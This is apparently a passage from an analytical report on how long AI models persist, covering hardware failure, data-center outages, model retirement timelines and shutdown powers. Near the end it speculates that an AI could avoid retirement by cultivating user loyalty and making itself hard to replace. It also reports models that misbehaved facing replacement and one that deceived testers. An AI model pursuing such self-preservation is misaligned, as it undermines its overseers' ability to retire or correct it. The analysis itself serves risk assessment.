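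Finding the cause can take much longer than fixing it. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, analyzed 72,550 repair tickets from one AI platform over four years, or about 50 a day. Faults confined to one layer of the system, such as the hardware or the software that monitors it, took 5.5 days on average to resolve. The 528 faults that involved the hardware, its built-in software, the diagnostic programs and the job scheduler took 36.5 days. About half of all tickets involved more than one layer.

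Even if every ticket took only 5.5 days, around 270 would be open at any moment. The earlier calculations assumed that staff replace a lost copy in a week, which now looks reasonable for an ordinary hardware fault and too optimistic for a complicated one. (Restoring a lost copy of the weights to a server that already works is much quicker.)

The tickets also allow a rough estimate of staffing. If each one took a technician two hours, 50 a day would occupy about 18 people full-time, not counting those who maintain power and cooling. The two hours are an assumption, and the true average could be several times higher or lower, but a platform of this kind still needs a permanent crew.

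Automated repair can also cause failures. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study of hundreds of cloud outages in which automated responses caused about 30% of the failures that spread from one component to others. Two repair programs can work against each other when each reacts to a different fault on the same server. An AI that managed its own data center could probably take over much of the diagnosis, and might do it better than present programs, but it would still need a person or robot to replace failed parts.

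### How long a chip lasts

Owners often retire a GPU long before it wears out. The V100s in *DumpsterCluster* cost thousands of dollars when new and had fallen to about $60 each, although they could still run a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The price fell because newer chips do more work with the same space and electricity. Kulkarni and colleagues put the time between GPU designs at 12 to 18 months. A company that sells access to a model has to care about that efficiency, but an AI that only needed to keep running could use old chips for as long as they worked. A rival with newer chips would, however, run many more copies, or larger models, on the same power.

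Only one of the 128 V100 GPUs failed in a year of continuous use, which is encouraging evidence about physical wear. This result may overstate the chip's reliability, because the builders had tested and sorted the hardware first and the weakest GPUs had presumably already failed with earlier owners. The A100 dates from 2020 and the H100 from 2022, so nobody can yet know how either will perform after 15 years of heavy use.

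Individual chips can deteriorate quickly. A100s and H100s have up to 512 spare rows of memory to replace rows that go bad, until the usable spares run out. Staff at Lablup's cluster saw one B200 use 254 replacement rows in 55 days, slowly at first and then more than 200 within about a week. The GPU had reported no critical error, and monitoring guidance from Nvidia treats errors of this type as harmless. Soon afterwards the server stopped recognizing the GPU, and staff replaced it.

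### If repairs stopped

These rates allow an estimate of how fast a fleet would shrink if nobody repaired it. If the rate of loss is constant, half the machines are gone after a time equal to 0.693 divided by the rate. At a loss of 5% a month, that is 0.693/0.05, or about 14 months.

| Assumption | Rate of permanent loss | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Every hardware failure ends a server, at IBM's higher rate | 5% a month | 14 months |
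| The same, at IBM's lower rate | 2% a month | 35 months |
| Half of all interruptions at the Llama 3 rate destroy a GPU | 9% a year | about 8 years |
| Only GPUs that staff would have replaced are lost, at the H100 rate on Delta | 0.8% a year | about 85 years |

The first two rows are pessimistic, because many logged failures need only a restart or a reseated card. The last row is far too optimistic, because it leaves out chip aging and failures in the rest of the server.

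Those other parts matter because a broken processor or network card can make working GPUs unusable. In *DumpsterCluster*, seven of the eight failed parts were of this kind. If its 128 GPUs were in 16 servers of eight, and each of the eight failures had permanently disabled a different server, half of the servers would have been lost in a year. That is about 4% of the original servers a month, which is within IBM's range. Some of those servers might have kept running with one fewer processor or network card, so the real loss would probably have been smaller. For a fleet that nobody maintains, a half-life of a few years seems more plausible to me than one of decades.

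The decline would be slower if technicians stayed and only the supply of new parts ended. They could repair servers with working parts from dead ones, such as processors and network cards, and the fleet would shrink at closer to the rate at which its scarcest part wore out.

All of these estimates assume that programs keep restarting machines after minor faults. Delta's A100 servers had a control-processor error every 25 days on average, and nearly all of these errors left the GPU unusable until a reboot. Without reboots, many of the servers could hang within months, but only 31 jobs ran into one of these errors, so the errors probably came in bursts on a few machines. A program can send the reboot command, so rebooting doesn't need a person on site.

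Losing half the machines would halve the number of copies of the AI that could run, but a model that fits on one server could keep running on a single working machine. A fleet of 10,000 servers would have to halve about 13 times to shrink to one, which would take around 15 years if 5% of the remaining servers failed each month and nearly 40 years at 2%. Aging would shorten both times, as would failures in the power and cooling equipment that the servers share, since one such failure can stop thousands of healthy machines on the same day.

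## Incident reports: power cuts, fires and the loss of whole sites

A data center can lose all its machines at once even if no chip fails, usually because its power supply fails. Large sites have several power sources, and each has to last until the next one takes over.

### From the grid to the fuel truck

When the grid fails, the batteries in the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) usually last several minutes, long enough for the diesel generators to start and a transfer switch to connect them to the site. Full fuel tanks often last one or two days at full load, after which the site depends on deliveries. These are harder to get in a long blackout, because fuel depots need electricity for their pumps and hospitals need diesel too.

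The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in operation, had 946 megawatts of IT power (power for the computers alone). A large diesel generator burns about 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, so running those computers on diesel would take about 255,000 liters an hour, or about 12 million liters for two days. Cooling would add to that. These figures only indicate scale, since an operator may not install enough diesel generators to run a site of this size.

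Switching off most of the machines would make the fuel last far longer. A tank that runs the whole site for two days could run 1% of it for about 200 days.

| What stays on | Diesel per hour | How long a 30,000-liter tanker load lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole site, 946 megawatts | 255,000 liters | 7 minutes |
| 1% of the site | 2,550 liters | 12 hours |
| One server with eight GPUs, 10 kilowatts | 2.7 liters | 15 months |

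The last row is somewhat optimistic, because small generators burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour. An engine running around the clock also needs an oil change every few hundred hours, so someone would have to visit it dozens of times in those 15 months.

Some operators now build gas-fired power stations on site, which get their fuel by pipeline instead of by truck. But a site can't easily store much gas, so a broken pipe or a failed compressor station could soon stop the supply. In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) of the Uptime Institute, which advises data centers on reliability, say the risks of these power stations are still unclear, especially when a data center's owner runs the plant instead of a power company.

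Solar panels need no fuel, but they need space and batteries. Panels in a sunny place produce about a fifth of their rated output on average, so supplying 946 megawatts around the clock would take roughly 4,700 megawatts of panels, covering about 95 square kilometers. Fourteen hours of darkness would require 13,000 megawatt-hours of batteries. The single server would need about 50 kilowatts of panels and 140 kilowatt-hours of storage, about as much as two electric cars hold, and more for cloudy weeks.

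Power therefore limits how many copies of an AI can run much more than whether any can run. One server with its own solar panels could in principle work for years without fuel, and a fault in the server would probably stop it before a lack of power did.

### How often sites fail

In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, 47% of respondents said their organization had had an outage in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020. At a constant rate, 47% over three years is about a 19% chance of an outage each year. A tenth of the respondents who had an outage called their worst one serious or severe, which works out to about a 1.6% chance per year of an outage that bad.

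Severe outages rarely destroy a site, and many of these organizations own more than one. The earlier calculations used an invented 10% yearly chance of losing the copy at each site, which is therefore much too high for a normally run data center in peacetime.

Power was the main cause of 56% of the respondents' most damaging recent outages, up from 45% a year earlier, but with only 85 and 96 answers, that difference could easily be chance. Uptime doesn't count the grid as a cause because it expects sites to cope with losing grid power, so these are mostly failures of the site's own equipment. Among operators whose services had gone down because of power problems, 39% named UPS failures as a common cause, 34% named transfer switches and 28% named generators, according to Donnellan and colleagues.

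Most operators have spare power equipment. In the 2026 survey, 44% mainly used a full duplicate of their power system and another 40% had one unit more than they needed. Yet 89% of those who had suffered an outage thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. A duplicate generator doesn't help much if staff have set up both wrongly. The share of operators who had difficulty filling vacancies also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 53%, and electrical work was one of the two areas with the largest skills gaps.

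AI sites may be less reliable than the average data centre. Donnellan and colleagues report that some companies quickly built large training sites with designs similar to cryptocurrency mines and little backup, though newer sites tend to have more. A worldwide shortage of generators, transformers and uninterruptible power supplies has also led some owners to buy second-hand or unproven equipment, which seems to have contributed to several failures.

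Training an AI model can wear out a data center's equipment. Thousands of GPUs start and stop in unison, so the site's power demand can rise or fall within seconds by as much as a town uses. Malik (2026) reports in a Bloomberg article, *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers*, that these swings make batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected. The head of Mainspring Energy told Malik that half the load of a gigawatt site can switch on and off every few seconds. Mainspring works on local power systems for data centers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Malik's account is plausible, but Donnellan and colleagues say that the frequency and causes of failures at AI training sites are not yet well understood. A service that answers many unrelated requests should put less strain on its equipment, because its load is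 smoother.

Public counts of accidents seem to contradict Uptime's falling outage rate. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* bases its headline on the Energy Incident Register, a list compiled from published reports. ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026), a Russian article on the same data, reports 8 incidents in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 by mid-October 2026.

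The number of data centers almost certainly did not grow that fast. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centers' electricity use had grown by about 12% a year since 2017. Even twice that growth would raise 8 incidents to only about 10. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because a split at least as uneven as 8 and 20 would occur only about 4% of the time if the true rate had stayed the same.

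The longer trend is weaker than the headline suggests, because the register's compilers are still adding old cases. After the first reports, the total rose from 93 to 174, but the number from 2024 or later rose only from 47 to 50, so the count for earlier years went from 46 to 124. If those earlier incidents all date from 2010 to 2023, their average rises from about 3 a year to about 9, and 2024 looks like an ordinary year. The increase since 2024 may be real, but growing press interest in data centers could explain part of it.

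The total number of fires can also rise because there are more data centers, even if each site is as safe as before. Uptime Institute's *Major data center fire highlights criticality of IT services* (2022) found that fires were not increasing relative to the number of data centers. By 2026, Donnellan and colleagues saw a gradual rise in major fires. They identified lithium-ion batteries as a clear contributor, but thought the rapid building of new sites might also explain part of the rise.

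Backup equipment causes many of the accidents. Published reports identified the failed equipment in 40 of the register's first 93 incidents. Of those 40, 22 involved equipment in a UPS or battery room and 15 involved a backup generator. In June 2026, a fire in a battery room badly damaged a data center in New Delhi and may have destroyed customers' data, according to Uptime Institute's *Mitigating lithium-ion fire risks* (2026). Batteries are still worth having, but they add a small chance of losing the building.

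All these sources miss most of the occasions when the backup worked, because a generator that starts on time isn't news. An older DCD article counted about 1.5 major fires a year and warned that the industry's secrecy had certainly hidden many more. Uptime also keeps a confidential database of abnormal incidents at its members' sites, and most of those incidents never led to an outage. Case reports are good evidence of how a site can fail and what it can lose, but they can't show how often other sites get through the same trouble unharmed.

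### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

A national blackout is a partial exception, because it is publicly known which sites lost the grid. On April 28, 2025, at 12:33 Spanish time, the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. According to ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, the transmission network was working again in Portugal shortly after midnight and in Spain at about 4 a.m.

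Large data centers in both countries switched to generators, and their operators generally reported that the sites kept running. A site the size of Colossus 2 would have burned about 4 million liters of diesel in those fifteen and a half hours, or more than 130 tanker loads.

The power cut affected users more than data centers. Many mobile phone masts have batteries that last only a few hours, and Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, recorded internet use falling by about 80% in Spain and 90% in Portugal. An AI hosted in Madrid would probably have kept its weights and its running copies, but lost most of its local users for less than a day.

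Most people in the two countries also got through that day, without generators. A blackout of several weeks would be much harder on a data center, which would need fuel deliveries throughout. It would also be hard on people, who need pumped water and refrigerated food.

### Outages at three AI companies on one morning

Services from different companies can fail together if they use the same site. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific Time, and a second period of errors followed. Several Claude models had errors until as late as 9:16, which Anthropic blamed on an infrastructure problem. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

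SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its compute center in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologized to its "compute partners", the other companies that use its machines. Nobody has established a common cause for the three companies' outages, and OpenAI's routing error sounds like a separate problem.

But the apology does show that trouble at one site affected more than one company. Dividing an AI's copies between owners may therefore not protect the copies, because two companies with separate managers, budgets and software can still rent machines in the same building.

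The companies lost service for minutes or hours. Any machines that stopped in Memphis would also have lost their running copies and any unsaved work. There is no sign that any company lost weights, and SpaceXAI said it had restored all its systems.

A service can also fail while every building is intact, because extra sites don't protect against a bug they all share. In November 2026, Microsoft's Exchange Online email service was down for nearly a day, leaving 450 million users without their inboxes. Microsoft traced the failure to two bugs in its network software, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*).

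Outages caused by attacks on software can last even longer. Donnellan and colleagues list a 2025 ransomware attack that stopped online sales at the British retailer Marks & Spencer for 46 days. Of the publicly reported outages that year, 55% ended within 12 hours. But the share lasting more than 48 hours has risen for two years, partly because damaged cables take a long time to repair.

### The Daejeon fire

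In September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a South Korean government data center in Daejeon. The battery had gone into thermal runaway, in which a cell gets hot enough to start reactions that heat it further and cause the same reactions in the cells around it. Donnellan and colleagues report that the fire injured staff and disrupted hundreds of systems, including emergency services.

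Restoring the services often took weeks and sometimes months. Staff could rebuild a system on other machines if they had its data and software somewhere else.

The government could, at some expense, restore services and replace the burned machines, but it could not recover a shared drive on which officials kept their work files. ServerNews put the loss at 858 terabytes. The drive had no copy elsewhere, which officials attributed to its size.

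An AI company would have much less excuse for losing a model's weights this way, because sending one terabyte over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes, whereas 858 terabytes would take eight days. Secrecy is a better reason to keep few copies, since each extra copy gives thieves another target. A company that guards its newest model very closely may therefore be more likely to lose it in a fire.

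The records that running copies produce are easier to neglect than the weights. An AI agent that works on a project for a year might build up notes, test results and logs much larger than its weights, and an operator might well decide they are too big to copy, as the South Korean government did with its drive. A fire would then leave the model intact but erase everything it had learned during the project.

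### Drone strikes on cloud data centers

On March 1, 2026, objects hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, according to an AWS notice that 404 Media quoted. Iran was attacking the country in retaliation for US and Israeli strikes. Fortune (2026) reports that drones hit two AWS sites in the Emirates directly, and another landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* says this was possibly the first time anyone had targeted such facilities in a war.

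AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers that can take over from one another. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the standard recovery plans, which rely on moving work to another zone. A region's zones are far enough apart to protect them from a single fire, but AWS keeps them within about 100 kilometers of one another, so the same drones can reach all of them.

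Recovery was slow and incomplete. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that at the end of April, AWS still expected recovery to take several months and its status page listed 37 disrupted services in the Emirates. In mid-September, more than six months after the attack, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in the zone where the first fire had started. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, adds that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage there had spread across several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand.

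A data center that uses as much electricity as a city is in some ways an easier target than a human ruler, because it can't be moved, hidden or sheltered in a bunker. But the model survives if its weights are also stored elsewhere, and an operator who expects an attack can send a copy abroad in minutes if the network still works. Moving the computing is much harder because it requires finding free chips and power elsewhere.

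The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but the military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. If they did, it would have lost running copies and some capacity, though the same weights would still have been available elsewhere. However, AWS leaves remote backups to its customers, so a company that had trained its own version of a model and stored it only in the burned zone would have lost that model permanently.

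## Decisions on record: how operators and governments withdraw an AI's compute

The fires, blackouts and drone strikes described above destroyed buildings and data and interrupted service for days, but none is reported to have permanently taken a major model out of service. Operators routinely retire models themselves. Between July 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic retired Claude models on eight dates, about once every two months.

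### What an operator can do, and what it can undo

| Operator's decision | What it ends | Can the operator reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a process | One running copy | It can start a new copy, but any unsaved working memory is gone |
| Revoke access to accounts, tools or networks | Part of the AI's position | Yes, usually in minutes |
| Cut a quota | Some of the running copies, or their speed | Yes |
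| Move chips to another model | The running copies on those chips | Yes, once chips are free again |
| Retire a version | Most of its position | Yes, while someone keeps the weights |
| Delete the weights | The model, once no other copy exists | No |

Only the last decision is irreversible for the model. The others can still keep it inactive for years, because an operator short of chips has little reason to run an old model on them again.

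A company can have too few chips to offer even its best models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that the company had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

An operator can also reduce a model's role without announcing a retirement. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to a different model during a sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

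Companies say they "deprecate" a model when they announce its end, and "retire" it or "shut it down" on the day requests to it start to fail. A retired model may still be running elsewhere. The dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* apply only to platforms Anthropic operates, while Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's services set their own. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Customers who have trained their own version of an OpenAI model normally lose it on the same day as the original.

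### How long a model stays in service

The table lists every Claude model that Anthropic has released since March 2024 and later retired from its standard service for developers. The retirement dates come from Anthropic's list, and the release dates come from endoflife.date, a volunteer-run site that tracks when software loses support. The table treats Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on its scheduled date.

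| Model | Released | Retired | Days in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 4, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 672 |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | March 4, 2024 | July 21, 2025 | 504 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 13, 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 768 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, first version | June 21, 2024 | October 28, 2025 | 494 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, second version | October 22, 2024 | October 28, 2025 | 371 |
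| Claude Haiku 3.5 | October 22, 2024 | February 19, 2026 | 485 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 24, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 360 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 389 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 389 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 427 |

Another 17 models from the same period were still in service on November 30, 2026. Leaving them out could make the typical life look too short, and treating that day as the end of their lives certainly would. The usual solution is to count each live model only up to the age it has reached:

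1. Of the 28 models, 13 reached an age of 360 days. Three of them retired at 360, 365 and 371 days, which leaves 10/13, or 77%.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 was 371 days old and still running, so it drops out of the count. Nine models remain, and two of them retired at 389 days. The share surviving falls to 77% × 7/9, or 60%.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 drops out in the same way at 411 days. Of the six models left, one retired at 427 days, and 60% × 5/6 is just under 50%.

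The median service life is therefore 427 days, or 14 months. This figure is fragile because the share of models surviving fell only just below half at 427 days, and the next retirement came at 485 days. Fifteen of the live models are too young to affect the result.

Claude models seem to be retiring sooner than they used to. The three released in March 2024 lasted between 17 and 25 months. Anthropic has already retired four of the five it released between May and October 2025, after 12 to 14 months. The earliest retirement date it publishes is now generally one year after release, so a model is fairly safe from retirement in its first year but not in its second. The constant failure rate used in the earlier calculations would fit this pattern poorly.

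OpenAI keeps its models longer than Anthropic does. The same method, applied to the general text models released since March 2024 in endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, gives a median of 630 or 687 days (21 or 23 months), depending on which of two release dates is used for o3-pro. That median is based on only six retirements. Google has been closer to Anthropic. Google Cloud's *Model versions*, as of May 2026, lists seven Gemini text models released since March 2024 with retirement dates up to June 2026. Four were given exactly one year and the longest-lived was given 16 months, but Google promised three newer models at least 15 months each.

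All of these lifetimes measure how long a model stays in service. A model is usually withdrawn from public use long before the chips it runs on wear out, and its weights can outlast both the service and the chips.

### Chips, successors and safety

Anthropic retires old models to make room for new ones, because each model needs chips held ready even when few people use it. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

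OpenAI's *Deprecations* attributes one group of shutdowns to declining use and another to reliability and a wish to make choosing a model easier for developers. Google announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out. These reasons are hard to separate in practice, because a better successor draws users away, and the operator then earns more by running the successor on the same chips.

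Safety plays a smaller part in the lists. OpenAI reserves the right to shorten its notice periods over safety or compliance concerns, but it doesn't mention a dangerous model in its explanations for the individual shutdowns. Both companies describe their newer models in general terms as safer.

Operators usually name a successor when they retire a model. If "the AI" means a family of models or a set of goals, most retirements are therefore closer to replacing a version of the AI than ending it. An exception was the video generator Sora 2, which OpenAI withdrew from its developer service on September 24, 2026, 359 days after release, with no replacement listed.

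### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

Users can delay a model's retirement, as they did when OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024 and, according to Wu, remained the default for 451 days, longer than any model since the original ChatGPT. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the model menu.

Users complained at once that GPT-5 was colder, and some had practical objections. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, describes people who had spent a long time learning how GPT-4o behaved and built their work around it. One called its sudden loss a huge blow to business. Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, as users canceled subscriptions. Altman also promised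 "plenty of notice" before any later removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

The second removal came about six months later. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said it had built the qualities people missed into newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure somewhat understates demand, because free users had lost the option in August. Even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in the summer of 2025.

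The protest continued, and Wu collected 61,846 original posts about it from August 2025 to March 2026, but this time OpenAI did not give way. Users had kept the model available for an extra half a year. They could make it difficult to remove for a while, but they couldn't stop the company from improving its replacement until few people were left to object.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* relays one critic's opinion that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement, and that this resistance was itself evidence of a problem. GPT-4o did not need to plan this. A more capable system that deliberately cultivated its users' loyalty might have a better chance of avoiding retirement, especially if those users included the people who decide which models stay.

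Developers kept access to some versions of GPT-4o for longer. OpenAI shut down the first of these on October 23, 2026, and will shut down the last two on January 14, 2027, two years and eight months after the model's release. Developers lost the version that ChatGPT users knew best sooner. OpenAI had offered it under a name that always pointed to the newest update, removed that name in February 2026, and had not released a permanent copy by the time Wu wrote.

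### Promises to keep the weights

Anthropic has limited its own freedom at the last step in the table by promising to preserve the weights of every publicly released model and of future models with significant use inside the company. Anthropic calls this a small and low-cost step, which is right because storing a model requires disk space but not the chips needed to run it.

Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences for later models, without promising to act on them. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users who valued particular models. Anthropic does all this partly for safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. A model that expects to be stored may have less reason to resist being replaced.

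Anthropic's promise to keep model weights is voluntary, and the company could withdraw it. Even under the promise, Anthropic could delete a model that it trained but abandoned before anyone used it much. Google Cloud describes its retired models as "permanently deactivated", which doesn't make clear whether Google keeps the weights.

### Stopping a model before release

A developer can also withhold a model before release. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn’t quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to release it in October in both ChatGPT and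 its coding agent Codex. OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without human help. But in tests it tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is good evidence that a company will give up an expensive model over safety. It is much weaker evidence that a company would stop developing models, because OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol one day after confirming the decision and GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. Shelving a model also doesn't require anyone to delete its weights.

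A pause that August had a similar outcome. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a coming model, Astra, and was pausing any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, less than four weeks later.

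### Orders from outside

Governments can withdraw an AI's compute too, although the existing rules mostly serve other purposes.

Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, covers electricity users of at least 75 megawatts, enough for about 7,500 AI servers at 10 kilowatts each. Those that connect after 2025 need equipment that lets the power company cut them off during a shortage. In an emergency, the grid operator can also tell sites with their own generators to switch to them or use less power. A data center cut off this way is in the same position as one in a blackout. The law protects the grid and gives nobody the power to stop a particular model. An operator with sites in other states could keep the same model running there.

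US chip rules have a slower effect. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centers instead of importing them. Since November 19, 2026, the owners of these data centers have needed a license for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

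Losing rented chips under the rule would reduce the number of copies Moonshot could run, but its existing weights would be unaffected. The loss may even help any one model persist, because the rule threatens the development of new models more than the survival of current ones, and a model without a successor is less likely to be replaced.

The US government came closer to switching off a model in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. The order, though aimed at some users, cut off all of them from two of the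 world's most capable models for more than two weeks without damaging any chips or files.

No US law specifically requires a developer to be able to shut down its models, as a supporter of the proposed AI Kill Switch Act notes in *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, published by Rep. Lieu's office. The July 2026 draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require certain companies to have that ability. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026).

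The draft's sponsors cited the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a security test. But Tom's Hardware notes that the draft excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so the same event probably would not trigger the new power.

### Why holding the switch may not be enough

People who think an AI would be easy to stop can point to the June suspension. The operator controls the machines, accounts and network, and an AI that runs only on those machines cannot answer requests once the operator stops serving it. There is no sign in the record of retirements that a model has ever prevented one.

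An operator that can shut down a model may not want to. Customers leave when a model they rely on disappears, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Companies and public bodies also build models into work that can't stop overnight, and the US military is among Claude's users. This is why OpenAI normally gives developers six months' notice before retiring its main models, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days. TechRepublic raises the concern that a shutdown ordered under the Kill Switch Act would also interrupt the businesses that depend on the model.

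Competition adds to the cost of pausing, because a company that stops alone may lose customers and investors to a rival whose model is no safer. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Anthropic was insisting that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were then preparing to go public.

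Both arguments are right, but they apply to different decisions. Stopping one version disrupts users little when they have a substitute. Retiring GPT-4o affected the 0.1% of ChatGPT's users who chose it each day, and they could move to a newer model. Turning off every model in ChatGPT would affect about a thousand times as many people and leave them with no substitute from OpenAI. Even in June 2026, Anthropic's customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, which was two weeks old.

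The cases here all concern particular models, not a company switching off everything it runs, so they are poor evidence about how quickly anyone would do that, even in an emergency. A company might hesitate for days over a decision that takes minutes to carry out, particularly if it had to accept certain losses to avert an uncertain danger.

Customers' economic dependence on an AI protects the service and, to some extent, the model family. It gives a particular version little protection and may even shorten its life, because customers want the better successor. An AI that cared only about its model family's goals would therefore benefit from customers depending on it. An AI that wanted its own weights to stay in use would have about 14 months at Anthropic, unless it could make itself harder to replace than GPT-4o was.

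### Released weights and the loss of a single switch

Everything so far assumes that one company controls the model, but anyone can download and run a model with open weights. In July 2025, Altman gave this as a reason for delaying OpenAI's first open model in years, saying that once weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back", AiNews reported.

 

The company wanted more time for safety tests, and released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that August.

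OpenAI could stop supporting those models tomorrow, but the copies on other people's disks would keep working. Deleting every copy would require all the holders to cooperate, including those nobody knows about. The operator is therefore no longer one of the shared dangers in the earlier calculations. Suppose 1,000 people hold a copy, each has a 10% chance per year of deleting or losing it, and nobody shares it again. By the formula for copies that nobody replaces, the last one would survive for about 75 years on average. People do share files, so a popular model could last much longer.

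Even if its weights survive, a model runs only while someone supplies a computer and electricity and wants its answers, and each of those people can switch off their own copy. The largest open models also need servers that few individuals own, so a government could reduce their use by putting pressure on the companies that host them. Stopping an open model everywhere would be difficult, because the government would have to find every machine that holds it, whereas in June 2026 the Department of Commerce had to deal with one company.

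## Historical statistics: how long human leaders last

The median national leader has stayed in office for 24 months, compared with 14 months in service for the median Claude model. The figure for leaders comes from the Archigos dataset. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a version that covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004.

Archigos lists the person who actually held power in each country. This is normally the prime minister in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential or mixed one, and the party chairman in a communist state. Archigos counts Rafael Trujillo as ruler of the Dominican Republic from 1938 to 1942, although he was not formally president then.

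The median time in office is 729 days and the mean is 1,523 days, or just over four years. The mean is much higher because a few leaders stayed for decades. The shortest-serving 5% lasted less than three weeks, and the longest-serving 5% lasted more than 16 years.

### How leaders lose office

Archigos classifies a leader's exit as "regular" if it follows the country's rules or customs, as retirement, term limits and election defeats do, and "irregular" if it breaks them, usually by force. Coups, revolts and assassinations are irregular, including coups that a foreign government secretly arranged but local forces carried out. Direct removal by another state, such as by invasion, is a separate category.

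The article's percentages include 169 leaders who were still in office at the end of 2004, but the table's shares exclude them. The table also gives a yearly rate for each kind of exit, which is the number of exits divided by the roughly 12,600 years that all 3,025 leaders combined spent in power.

| How the leader left | Number | Share of exits | Rate per year in office |
|---|---|---|---|
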